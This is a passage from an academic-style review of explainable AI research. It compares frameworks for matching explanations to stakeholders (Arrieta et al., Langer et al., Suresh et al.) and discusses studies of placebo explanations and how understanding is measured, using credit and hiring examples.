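The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. In an invented model, each late payment has a weight of 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, each late payment roughly doubles the odds if the other inputs stay the same. An applicant with a 10 per cent risk has odds of 1 to 9. One more late payment makes them about 2 to 9, which is a risk of about 18 per cent. A statistician can work this out from the formula, but an applicant who hears that the odds have doubled may well think the risk is now 20 per cent.

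Logistic regression can meet all three levels of transparency, so by the usual classification it needs no further explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that it may still need post-hoc techniques, mainly visualisation, when the audience is not expert. The same model can therefore belong in both of their main categories, depending on the audience. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities, and in 46 per cent when given natural frequencies, such as "18 out of 100 borrowers". The study compared formats rather than audiences, but it shows that people can be given the right number and still misunderstand it.

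Experts can also misread a model that is simple enough to calculate by hand, such as a logistic regression. Its weights partly reflect influences on the outcome that are missing from the data. A bank that fitted the model separately to two groups of customers might find a larger weight for late payments in one group and conclude that late payments matter more there, when the groups actually differed in something the bank had never recorded.

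However, the review does not apply this lesson consistently. Its summary table of model types lists post-hoc analysis as "Not needed" for logistic regression and every other transparent model. By the review's own definition, those entries are wrong, or at least correct only for experts.

### No route from audience to method

The same table lists recommended techniques for opaque models. For tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, the recommendation is simplification or feature relevance, and for recurrent neural networks it is feature relevance. The type of model determines the recommendation, so a bank that scores applicants with a tree ensemble would get the same advice for its engineers, its regulator and the people it refuses.

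A second taxonomy, for deep learning, is closer to being organized by purpose. It separates methods that explain how a network processes an input from methods that explain what information the network contains, and it puts networks built to be easier to interpret in a third group. The researchers compare choosing between the first two to debugging software, where a programmer may need either to trace what the program did or to inspect its stored data. This helps a developer, but it does not help anyone decide what to send an applicant.

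A fair defence is that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues never promised a selection procedure. They wanted to give newcomers a reference work and the field a common starting point, and they concede that their definition may be incomplete. A catalogue by model and technique is a sensible way to organise so large a literature. They also summarise four guidelines from an earlier study, which advise teams to:

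1. consider the context, including how complex an explanation the audience requires
2. prefer transparent models where possible
3. weigh the ethical and safety effects of any opaque model, and plan how to explain it
4. take account of people's cognitive abilities and limits

A team following these steps would at least ask about its audience before choosing a method, but it would have to find the answer itself.

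This defence accounts for the missing route to a method. It works less well for the goals, because Arrieta et al. went beyond reporting what papers said when they assigned each goal to particular audiences. Those assignments are best read as hypotheses. The definition also doesn't match the five profiles, since it describes an audience by skills and goals, while the profiles describe people's positions. For example, a statistician whose loan application is rejected counts as an "affected user" but has the skills to understand the regression behind the decision.

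Herrera, who co-wrote the review, has since accepted part of the criticism. In *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he writes that the taxonomy of post-hoc techniques still has to be connected with stakeholders' needs. But he stands by the definition, which he calls "a solid convergence point" for a field that cannot agree on its terms.

### Later work on language models

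In 2025, Herrera and several co-authors applied the definition to large language models and tried to supply the missing connection between audiences and kinds of explanation. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) matches four audiences with the explanations they prefer. Doctors get causal chains, highlighted symptoms and signs of uncertainty, while patients get analogies in everyday language. Regulators get audit logs and counterfactuals. Developers get scores for each piece of input text and tests that remove parts of the input. Managers are no longer included. These matches are much more usable than the 2019 goals, but Herrera calls the paper a conceptual reflection and supports them with illustrative scenarios, not studies with these groups.

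He also makes faithfulness a separate requirement and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The distinction is urgent for language models, which can write fluent explanations that misreport how an output came about. One of Herrera's own examples shows how easily this could happen. A lender's model refuses an applicant, and SHAP attributes −0.35 to a credit score of 580, −0.25 to an income of $25,000, −0.15 to existing debt and +0.10 to length of employment. The system turns these scores into a friendly reply that gives the credit score and income as reasons for the refusal and mentions the long employment as a strength. It leaves out the debt, which counted for more than the employment.

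When the applicant asks about a higher income, the system replies that about $43,000 would probably have been enough. SHAP scores do not give such a figure, and the example includes no other method that could have produced it. The applicant would probably find the exchange clear and easy to understand, so it might satisfy the 2019 definition, but they would have an incomplete list of reasons and an income target that perhaps nobody has checked against the model.

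Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, come closest to giving a procedure. Their framework, TAXAL, starts with the recipient's role. The designer then decides whether the need is cognitive (understanding), functional (practical use) or causal (faithful reasoning), and chooses a matching strategy. Plain-language reasons serve cognitive needs, feature attribution and debugging serve functional needs, and counterfactuals and tracing serve causal needs. Finally, the designer balances the three dimensions and revises the explanation after testing it in its real setting.

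TAXAL offers a way to choose an explanation method for a given audience, which the 2019 review lacked, but it is rough. It classes counterfactuals under causal needs, yet an applicant who wants to know what income would have secured the loan has a practical need, and a counterfactual meets it without revealing how the model reaches its decisions. The stakeholder table also groups owners with regulators and auditors because all of them want compliance and auditability. A bank and its regulator may both want records, but the bank has reasons to disclose less.

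Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, apply the audience idea to managing opacity. They argue that organisations should remove avoidable opacity, such as poor documentation or secrecy, but that opacity from a model's complexity will remain. Organisations should limit its effects through explanations suited to each role and then rely on oversight. In their example, a welfare agency rejects claims without giving reasons. After an audit, it adds specific grounds for each refusal, references to the rules and a way to appeal, but the system stays as complex as before.

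Herrera and Calderón think the critical question is whether people can challenge a decision and trust the institutions behind it, rather than whether they can see inside the system. This adds a concern with contesting decisions, which the nine goals lacked, but it also moves away from the original definition. A claimant might win an appeal based on the agency's rules without ever learning how the algorithm worked. By the 2019 standard, the system would still not be explainable to that claimant. An institution may also ask for trust in place of reasons it could have given, so the approach depends heavily on someone independent deciding which opacity is unavoidable.

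## Langer et al.'s model of stakeholders and what they want

Arrieta et al. named five audiences and nine goals but did not show how to get from these to an explanation method. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, keep the five groups and describe the steps by which an explanation could give each group what it wants. They call such a want a desideratum (plural desiderata), meaning any interest, goal, expectation, need or demand that a stakeholder has regarding a system. Examples are a job applicant's wish for a fair decision and a developer's need to find bugs. An explanation method succeeds if it helps to satisfy the desiderata that matter in a given situation, and testing this usually requires experiments with people.

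### From a method to a satisfied desideratum

Suppose a company uses software to score job applicants, and a hiring manager wants to know how far she can rely on the scores. In the model, an explanation helps her through three links:

1. An explanation method *provides information*, such as a chart of how much each part of a CV raised or lowered the score.
2. The information *facilitates understanding*. The manager sees that the software gives school grades a lot of weight.
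3. Her understanding *affects the satisfaction of her desideratum*. She can now tell that the scores are a poor guide to applicants who left school twenty years ago.

The outcome then feeds back into the choice of method. If the manager still can't judge the scores, the company should adjust the method or try another.

Information can be causal, contrastive or counterfactual, among other kinds, and it can come as text or pictures. It also varies in soundness (accuracy), completeness, novelty and complexity. Faithfulness is therefore only one of many properties in the model. An unfaithful chart would still break the chain, because the manager would misunderstand the software.

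Langer and colleagues suggest studying understanding through people's mental models, the inner pictures they use to explain what a system has done and predict what it will do next. Researchers can ask people to draw their mental model, predict an output or name the information the system uses. People already have a mental model before they see an explanation, and it may be wrong. For example, a manager who believes that the software just counts keywords will interpret the chart based on that belief.

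Context moderates the last two links, meaning that it changes the strength, or even the direction, of each effect. Technical detail may help an expert developer but confuse a novice, and it may help neither under time pressure. Context also affects how much understanding a person needs. People are likely to want more when money, relationships or rights are at stake, or when the outcome is bad for them. In one experiment that Langer and colleagues cite, information about how an algorithm worked affected people's sense of fairness only when the outcome violated their expectations. A company that tested its explanations on successful applicants might wrongly conclude that the explanations made no difference.

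The attention to context is realistic, but it makes the model hard to refute. If an explanation fails to help, one can always blame an unmeasured feature of the situation. Langer and colleagues accept that no one can anticipate every such influence, and recommend testing explanations in the field as well as in the laboratory.

One chain can also contain another. A regulator may never use the system directly and may rely on a developer or an expert user to explain it. That person's own desideratum, being able to explain the system, must be satisfied before the regulator's can be. The finance workers who had to justify an AI system's decisions to customers had the same desideratum. Langer et al.'s model accounts for this need, which Tomsett et al.'s roles left out.

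### Five classes and 29 desiderata

The five stakeholder classes are users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Users are people who act on a system's outputs, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, so the class combines Tomsett et al.'s operators and executors. Deployers decide where to use a system, as when a hospital manager buys diagnostic software. Regulators, who include ethicists, lawyers and politicians, set the legal and ethical rules. One person can belong to several classes, and members of the same class can differ in expertise and personality.

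Langer and colleagues found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainability as a way to satisfy some desideratum. They extracted 29 desiderata and recorded which publications had tested the claimed benefit. The table gives the two desiderata they discuss for each stakeholder class.

| Class | Desideratum | Works that asserted a benefit without testing it | Works that tested it |
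|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Usability | 13 | 0 |
| Users | Trust that matches the system's merits | 67 | 11 |
| Developers | Verification that the system works as intended | 13 | 0 |
| Developers | Performance | 18 | 3 |
| Affected parties | Fairness | 31 | 3 |
| Affected parties | Compliance with moral standards | 16 | 0 |
| Deployers | Acceptance of the system | 27 | 2 |
| Deployers | Legal compliance | 35 | 0 |
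| Regulators | Trustworthiness | 13 | 0 |
| Regulators | Accountability | 23 | 2 |

The review lists no test for 15 of the 29 desiderata. Researchers claimed and tested trust more often than any other benefit. Only two of the 11 tests of trust showed a clear effect, while three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. An inconclusive result may only mean that the study was too small, but the 11 tests are weak support for a claim that 67 other works made without evidence.

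The assignment of desiderata to classes is also weakly supported. Where a publication did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense. Apart from security, which all classes share, users have 13 desiderata, held alone or with one other class, while affected parties have only fairness, morality and informed consent. Privacy is assigned to users, although a rejected applicant has at least as much reason to care about it. The list also omits two of the purposes that Wachter and colleagues identified, contesting a decision and learning what to change next time. Langer and colleagues invite others to extend the list, and these two purposes would be good first additions.

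Other researchers have used the classes and desiderata without testing them in this way. Hummel and colleagues use the five classes in their work on the EU's AI Act. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the desiderata to the construction industry, where a site manager might need to judge whether a system that assesses safety risks is accurate and reliable.

### Being fair and being able to tell

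Langer and colleagues distinguish two facets of satisfying a desideratum. The *substantial* facet is satisfied if the system has the desired property, and the *epistemic* facet is satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has it. Hiring software that treats men and women alike satisfies the substantial facet of fairness even if no applicant can find this out. If the software discriminates and an applicant can show that it does, the epistemic facet is satisfied for her but the substantial facet is not.

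An explanation can always contribute to the epistemic facet, because information about a system can help someone assess any of its properties. Its effect on the substantial facet depends on the desideratum. An explanation that shows users how much autonomy they have also tends to give them more, because someone who understands a system's recommendation can decide more independently whether to follow it. For ethical compliance, an explanation may reveal that a system breaks a rule, but the violations will continue until someone changes the system. Usability is in between, since an explanation can make a system somewhat easier to use but can't make up for bad design.

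This distinction is probably the most useful part of the paper, because it prevents a common confusion between explaining a system and improving it. But "contribute" is a weak word. A rejected applicant who learns exactly how the software calculated her score may still be unable to tell whether the software is fair, because that can depend on how it treats other applicants.

#### When understanding lowers trust or helps people cheat

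People who know little about a system may trust it because they are unaware of its faults. Once they learn, for example, that it fails on noisy data, they can judge it better but may trust it less. Langer and colleagues describe this as a gain in epistemic satisfaction and a possible loss in substantial satisfaction. However, their table defines the desideratum as appropriate trust, so by that definition someone who loses trust in a faulty system has not lost anything. The deployer, who wanted people to accept the system, does lose something, so this is better described as a conflict between two stakeholders.

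Trust can also fall when the system has no faults to discover. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of the agents' behaviour reduced trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex. If so, the chain failed between information and understanding, and the drop in trust was unwarranted.

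Understanding a system can also help people game it by manipulating the inputs to get a better result. If a company explains why candidates scored badly on a selection test, later candidates may learn to produce the right answers without having the right abilities. The company may then have to choose between being transparent, which the law might require, and having a test that works. Langer and others found another such conflict in an earlier experiment, where extra information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable.

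Langer and colleagues recommend weighing such conflicts case by case. Some desiderata, they add, may not deserve to be satisfied, such as a driver's wish for a self-driving car that always puts the driver's survival first. They would use moral theory and the law to decide which desiderata are justified. This goes further than Tomsett et al., who left the conflicts largely to the system's owner, but it provides no ranking. It also gives no way to check a company's claim that an explanation would let people cheat, and a secretive company has an incentive to make that claim.

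### Working through fairness in both directions

The model is meant to help people choose a method for a new system and find out why an existing explanation has failed. Langer and colleagues illustrate both uses with a hypothetical group of users who want a system's outputs to be fair. If the users are hiring managers, choosing a method means working backwards from the desideratum:

1. Establish who the managers are, whether they are novices or experts, and whether anyone else's view of fairness matters, such as a regulator's.
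2. Decide what "fair" means here. It might mean that the software shortlists equal proportions of men and women.
3. Work out what the managers need to understand in order to judge whether the outputs are fair in that sense.
4. Identify information that would give them this understanding, such as the influence of race on the scores or a comparison of how the software treats different groups.
5. Choose a method that supplies this information, or develop one, and test it on managers.

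For the last step, Langer and colleagues expect the best choice to be a post-hoc, local method that either shows the relevance of each feature or lets users compare outcomes across groups. This is the least convincing part of the example, because equal treatment of men and women is a property of many outputs, and explaining a single output can't reveal it. They acknowledge that regulators with a general interest in fairness may need global methods, and these managers seem to be in the same position. A relevance score for race would also be useless if the software never received applicants' race but could infer it from their postcodes. Comparing groups avoids both problems, but it is closer to an audit than to an explanation of any decision, so following the steps carefully may lead away from the usual explanation methods.

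Diagnosis starts when a company already provides explanations but the managers' desideratum remains unsatisfied. Researchers first check whether managers can correctly tell whether the outputs are fair, explain why, and predict which inputs will produce unfair ones. Then they trace the problem back along the chain.

| What the researchers find | Where the problem is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can tell that the outputs are unfair | In the system, since the explanation has worked | Change the system |
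| Managers can't tell, although they have the right information | Between information and understanding | Adapt the content or format to the managers and their working conditions |
| Managers lack the right information, but the method could supply it | Between method and information | Adjust the method |
| Managers lack the right information, and the method can't supply it | Between method and information | Replace the method |

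For example, suppose each manager sees a chart of the features that affected one applicant's score. The managers read the charts correctly but can't tell whether the software disadvantages women. Redesigning the charts would not help, because each one covers only one applicant. The company needs a different method or a way of combining many charts.

The researchers can mark the managers' answers only if they already know whether the system is fair. In a laboratory, they can build a biased system on purpose. But a company that knew whether its own software was fair could tell the managers directly. The diagnosis is therefore most useful for testing a type of explanation on systems with known faults before relying on it elsewhere.

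### Placebo explanations

The model's central claim is that explanations satisfy stakeholders' desiderata by improving understanding. Placebo explanations can test this claim because they sound like explanations but contain no information that could improve anyone's understanding.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer (not the Langer of the 2021 model). A researcher approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher mentioned being in a rush, and 93 per cent if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

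Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to use the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten received real explanations of what the app calculated from the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were.

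Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Eight people in the placebo group agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who received real explanations and two who received none. The groups were tiny, every participant had a background in IT, and little depended on the choice of lunch, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

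#### A reply for the model

Langer and colleagues could reply that the placebos did not satisfy the desideratum, because users want appropriate trust and a sentence with no information can't help anyone decide how much to trust an app. This is a good reply for users, but a deployer may just want people to accept the system. Acceptance is also one of the 29 desiderata, and a placebo might increase it without improving anyone's understanding. The same is true of confidence and satisfaction, which are also states of mind. For these desiderata, the model needs a direct link from the mere presence of an explanation to substantial satisfaction.

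They could also say that the placebos worked through a feeling of understanding, which would keep the chain intact. But "understanding" would then have to include illusions of understanding, which the 2021 paper treats as a fault to look for.

A better defence is that people might read an explanation more critically when the decision matters to them, such as when they have just lost a job opportunity. The photocopier study found that people accept emptier reasons when a request is small, and Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk application. This defence is plausible, but it needs testing where people have something to lose.

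#### Later experiments

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured what people had learned as well as how they felt. They asked 189 participants at what age various imaginary people should start claiming a US Social Security pension. Waiting increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to receive it. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the right answer. One group also received useful explanations, such as that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later. Another group received placebo explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. A third group received no explanations. Everyone then took a test without help.

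People who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years in the placebo group and 2.87 years with no explanations. The difference between useful and placebo explanations was statistically significant. Compared with no explanations, useful ones made a significant difference to the bonus payments that rewarded accuracy, but not to the error itself. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar gain in test performance from the same researchers' earlier work with chess puzzles.

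These results support the link from information to understanding, since only useful explanations improved performance. They count against the idea that understanding is how every desideratum gets satisfied, because better understanding did not make people more satisfied with the agent. The results do not show that placebo explanations satisfy people more than no explanation. The group without explanations had none to rate, and when all three groups were asked how well the practice had prepared them, the placebo group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations. The explanations were about pension rules, and people may respond differently to explanations of how an AI model works.

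Poor explanations can also make people underestimate a system's accuracy. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found this effect when they showed people explanations of image classifications that made little sense to humans. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study in which placebo explanations increased trust only if people thought they came from a human. A placebo seems to work best when it sounds reasonable and gives people no reason to examine it.

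Markus Langer, the lead author of the 2021 paper, worked on an experiment suggesting that even an explanation with real information can have a placebo-like effect. In the experiment, reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants with help from software. The software's suitability scores were 40 per cent too low for three of the applicants. Half of the participants also saw a chart of the features behind each score, which should have exposed the errors. In one chart, for example, an applicant's final grade counted heavily against them, although the CV showed that it was above average.

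People who saw the charts rated their understanding higher than the others did, averaging 3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale. But when the scores were wrong, people with charts stayed closer to them than people without. The charts also did not make the wrong scores seem more unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may matter more than its content, or that a feeling of understanding is enough to make people follow a system. They did not measure actual understanding, so they can't tell whether people misread the charts or never compared them with the CVs. A company that only asked its managers whether they understood the software would have thought the charts were a success.

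### Measuring understanding by what people can do

If people's sense that they understand is a poor guide, researchers need another measure. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a paper that shares two authors with the 2021 model, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding in terms of abilities. They distinguish six groups of abilities and illustrate them with hiring software that ranks an applicant called April.

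| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | A manager can read the output as meaning that April ranks tenth |
| Assessing | April can judge whether a protected attribute, such as gender, influenced her rejection |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can foresee that the software will rank April highly |
| Intervening | April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can make the software fairer |
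| Explaining | Someone can describe which inputs and steps produced the ranking |
| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of a fair and accurate system and how they fit together |

Abilities lower in the table are usually more demanding, but the order is not strict. Someone may be able to explain how the software works without knowing enough about the job to assess whether a ranking is sensible. An explanation only has to produce the ability that the stakeholder's desideratum requires, even if others are more demanding. April needs to assess one decision, while Sam, an auditor who checks whether the software is fair overall, needs to assess its statistical behaviour and predict whether it will stay fair.

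Most of these abilities are easy to turn into experimental tasks. LIME's developers tested assessment by asking people to choose between classifiers that were equally accurate but used different strategies. They also asked people to find out why a classifier failed and then improve it. Other researchers asked people to predict what a decision tree would do with a new case. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested designing, which is probably too difficult for most studies.

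This approach gives the model a much stronger answer to placebos. A placebo may make April feel that she understands her rejection, but it won't enable her to detect discrimination, and an experiment can show this. The approach also changes the status of the model's central claim. If understanding whether the software is fair means being able to assess its fairness, then anyone who understands this has epistemic satisfaction by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can still test whether a particular method gives people this ability, and whether having it leads anyone to make the system fairer.

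The account also depends on choosing the right ability. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, builds on this account but says that people understand something if they have one or more of the relevant abilities. This is too lenient, because a manager who could only read April's rank would count as understanding the software. Speith and colleagues avoid this by tying each ability to a desideratum.

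*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) offers a rival account that separates comprehension (knowing that something is the case) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Both can range from shallow to deep, and people need deep forms of both to act for themselves. On this account, April could comprehend that her short work history led to her rejection without knowing how to improve her chances. The abilities account can also describe her situation, since she can explain the decision but not intervene. The two accounts therefore differ less than they first appear, and the abilities are easier to test.

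The experiments so far leave part of the chain unmeasured. Hunsicker and colleagues recorded whether people trusted the system and felt they understood it, but not whether they could do anything new with the charts. Shymanski and colleagues tested an ability, but the explanations were about pensions. A fuller test would give people real explanations, placebo explanations or no explanations of software with a known bias, then measure whether they could detect the bias and whether they trusted the software. If the placebo group trusted it as much as the others but did not detect the bias, the result would support the model's claim about epistemic satisfaction and count against its claim about trust.

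## Suresh et al.'s alternative to roles

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that lists of roles hide differences between people in the same role, such as an experienced doctor and a newly qualified one. They propose describing people by what they know and, separately, by what they need.

### Objections to lists

Suresh et al. criticize lists that sort people by role, as Tomsett et al. did, and lists that sort them by expertise, usually on a scale from novice to expert.

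Suresh and colleagues think both types are too coarse. Some lists have a role called "consumer", which could mean a doctor or a patient, and Tomsett et al.'s "executor" is just as ambiguous.

Lists of roles also conflate what people know with what they need. Creators are listed as needing detail about individual outputs and features, apparently because they are the machine learning experts. But an auditor may want the same detail without having a developer's expertise. A designer who assumes that expertise and the need for detail go together might give the auditor too little detail, or present it in a form that only a developer can understand.

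Another objection is that lists treat roles as static. People change roles, and their needs can change within one role as they get used to a model. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an interview study that supports this. Participants took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold.

Scales of expertise also leave out what people learn from experience. Suresh and colleagues cite a study of medical practitioners who asked for an "AI primer", which would make them novices on such a scale. But the practitioners knew from experience with other clinical technology that the model would sometimes be wrong, and they could suggest cases to test it on.

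### Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts

To build their alternative to roles, Suresh et al. collected passages about users and their needs from papers on interpretability. They then looked for useful concepts in other fields, including education, law and participatory research (where the people under study help run the project). They labelled the passages, grouped the labels and discussed them weekly. The kinds of knowledge in their framework come from models of expertise by James Fleck and Michael Eraut.

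*Formal* knowledge is theory that people learn through long education. *Instrumental* knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn through demonstration and practice. *Personal* knowledge consists of experience, memories and values, and is hard to write down. Each kind can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the data) and the milieu (the physical and social setting).

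| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of how a model learns | Using software toolkits and ready-made models | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
| Data domain | Medical theory or case law | Experience with medical devices or software that searches legal documents | Memories of similar cases |
| Milieu | Social theory, for example about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of residents' race | Familiarity with virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms | Values, attitudes and experience of living in a particular culture |

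The milieu is the most unusual part of the scheme. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it covers only the model and its data. They think it should also mention, for example, how redlining shaped the data or how hard it is for people with a criminal record to find work. Zednik's why-questions also concern factors outside the system, but Suresh and colleagues ask for more. A bank may not know why earlier borrowers from one district defaulted, and an applicant who just wants to know which debt to pay off first doesn't need the history. It seems more reasonable to expect this context in an explanation for someone assessing whether the system is fair.

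### Goals, objectives and tasks

The other half of the scheme arranges needs in three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. People cannot achieve the goals directly, so they pursue them through objectives, which they meet by performing tasks. The table illustrates the objectives and tasks with a bank's scoring model.

| Level | Need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand the model | Grows through repeated use |
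| Goal | Build trust in the model | May grow with understanding, or through regulation |
| Objective | Debug or improve the model | An engineer or a customer finds an error |
| Objective | Ensure compliance with standards | An internal auditor checks the model against lending rules |
| Objective | Decide how to act on the output | A loan officer decides how much weight to give a score |
| Objective | Justify an action | The officer explains a refusal to a customer |
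| Objective | Understand how one's data are used | A past borrower asks whether the bank used their records to train the model |
| Objective | Learn about the domain | An economist looks for early signs of default |
| Objective | Contest a decision | An applicant or their lawyer challenges a refusal |
| Task | Assess the reliability of one prediction | Check whether this applicant's score is doubtful |
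| Task | Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Notice that the model penalises one postcode for no good reason |
| Task | Find out what information the model uses | List the records that go into the score |
| Task | Understand the influence of different factors | See how far late payments raise the risk |
| Task | Understand the model's strengths and limits | Learn that it does badly with self-employed applicants |

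One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination helps an applicant contest a refusal and helps a loan officer decide whether to rely on the score. The table omits explanation methods because they are ways of carrying out tasks. A counterfactual, for instance, is one way to detect discrimination.

Suresh et al. do not tie any need to a particular role. They sort the objectives by when they tend to arise, but only into broad phases such as development and immediate use, because a stricter timeline might have brought back the old role categories. They credit their reading in law and participatory research for two objectives that earlier surveys had missed: contesting a decision and understanding how one's data are used.

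### Describing a loan officer

A loan officer who has worked at the same branch for 20 years, for example, might have three kinds of knowledge in the data domain: formal knowledge of lending rules, instrumental knowledge of the bank's old scorecards, and personal knowledge of borrowers who fell behind when a factory closed but later caught up. She has no formal knowledge of machine learning. Her personal knowledge of the milieu includes which part of town banks used to avoid. Her objectives are to decide how far to rely on a score, justify refusals to customers and help improve the model.

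This description suggests an explanation that uses the scorecard's familiar categories and shows similar past borrowers, whom she can compare with those she remembers. A new colleague with the same training would have the same role and formal knowledge, but would probably find the past cases less useful.

*Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) reports workshops at a bank that support part of this account. Only the data scientists needed information about sensitive attributes, such as race or gender. The loan officers needed a way to tell the data scientists about "questionable" attributes that the model should not use. The loan officers therefore shared the data scientists' objective of improving the model, although building it was not their job. But the researchers described these different needs by job title alone, so the workshops are also evidence that roles can be informative.

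The scheme does not match profiles to explanation methods. Suresh and colleagues suggest drawing on psychology for this. Experienced people tend to group details into larger concepts, so the officer might prefer a single entry for "affordability" to separate entries for income and debt. A questionnaire could show whether someone prefers to decide by intuition or by analysis, and intuitive people might do better with examples. The suggestions are sensible, but the designer still has to choose the method, as with Arrieta et al.'s audiences.

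### What the researchers found in 58 papers

Suresh and colleagues assessed how well their framework describes existing work and helps people evaluate explanations, and whether it suggests new ideas. For the first test, they coded 58 papers on interpretability. At least two team members coded each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Every kind of knowledge and every need appeared in more than one paper. The table shows how many papers mentioned each kind of knowledge.

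| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Data domain | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

The literature had largely overlooked people with formal knowledge of the milieu, such as ethicists, who understand the social setting in theory. It also covered people's needs unevenly. Debugging a model and justifying an action each appeared in 21 papers, but contesting a decision appeared in only seven and understanding how one's data is used in six. Most papers on the last two needs argued on legal grounds that people have them, and did not develop methods to meet them.

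The good coverage is not very surprising, since the researchers had derived the categories from the same literature and did the coding themselves, although they included papers they had not used before. The gaps are more informative, but the sample left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, so it can't show how common each need is across the field.

A few needs did not fit the framework, such as persuading users. Suresh and colleagues excluded persuasion because a company imposes it on users, whereas the needs in their framework come from the stakeholders themselves. But the company is also a stakeholder, and persuading users is one of its needs. This need fits in Langer and colleagues' list, under the deployer's wish for acceptance.

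Suresh and colleagues illustrated how the framework could help with evaluation by considering who should take part in a study. If doctors are hard to recruit, medical students might replace them, because they share some formal knowledge. But a study of loan explanations may be unrealistic if its participants lack applicants' personal knowledge of the milieu. To show how the framework could also prompt new ideas, they imagined someone who has read a lot about recommendation algorithms that radicalise people. This person might distrust any model at first, so an explanation could begin with a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses. These examples are plausible, but the researchers did not test them with designers or users.

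They also admit that "personal knowledge" and "milieu" are broad categories that, like roles, may conflate distinct things. In their own coding, for example, they generally placed a patient's personal knowledge in the data domain but a loan applicant's in the milieu, reasoning that finance is part of everyday life. But someone who has been refused a loan three times may know lending as well as a long-term patient knows an illness.

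### The cost of a more exact description

Recording only whether a person has each of the nine kinds of knowledge gives 512 possible profiles, before any needs are added. That is too many for a bank to write a separate explanation for each. The bank would also have to find out what people know, and Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge the hardest kind to define.

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* condenses the scheme into four groups and loses the kind of detail that the scheme was meant to add. Its life insurance example puts doctors and an insurance expert in the same group, "data domain experts", although they know different things. It also describes auditors as having knowledge only of the milieu, whereas Suresh and colleagues had suggested that auditors' instrumental knowledge may span machine learning and the data domain.

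Other papers use simpler categories. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes only knowledge of the domain, data analysis and AI. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, still sorts people by expertise or role. *PONTE* (2026), a paper on generating personalised explanations, cites both halves of Suresh et al.'s scheme but notes that personalisation methods remain largely experimental.

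There is some evidence that the extra detail can be worth having. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of a phone app that identifies birds. Although they all used the same app, those who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds wanted more explanation. Everyone wanted practical information that would help them work with the app, which a designer could have provided without profiles. The scheme also doesn't account for a user's interest in the subject, which is not a kind of knowledge.

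In a larger study, *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the most influential words highlighted. They recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and personality. Only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the system. This is weak evidence against Suresh et al.'s scheme, because the participants came from the general public, so few were probably machine learning experts. But it suggests that designers should check whether a characteristic matters before tailoring explanations to it.

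### How defenders of roles can reply

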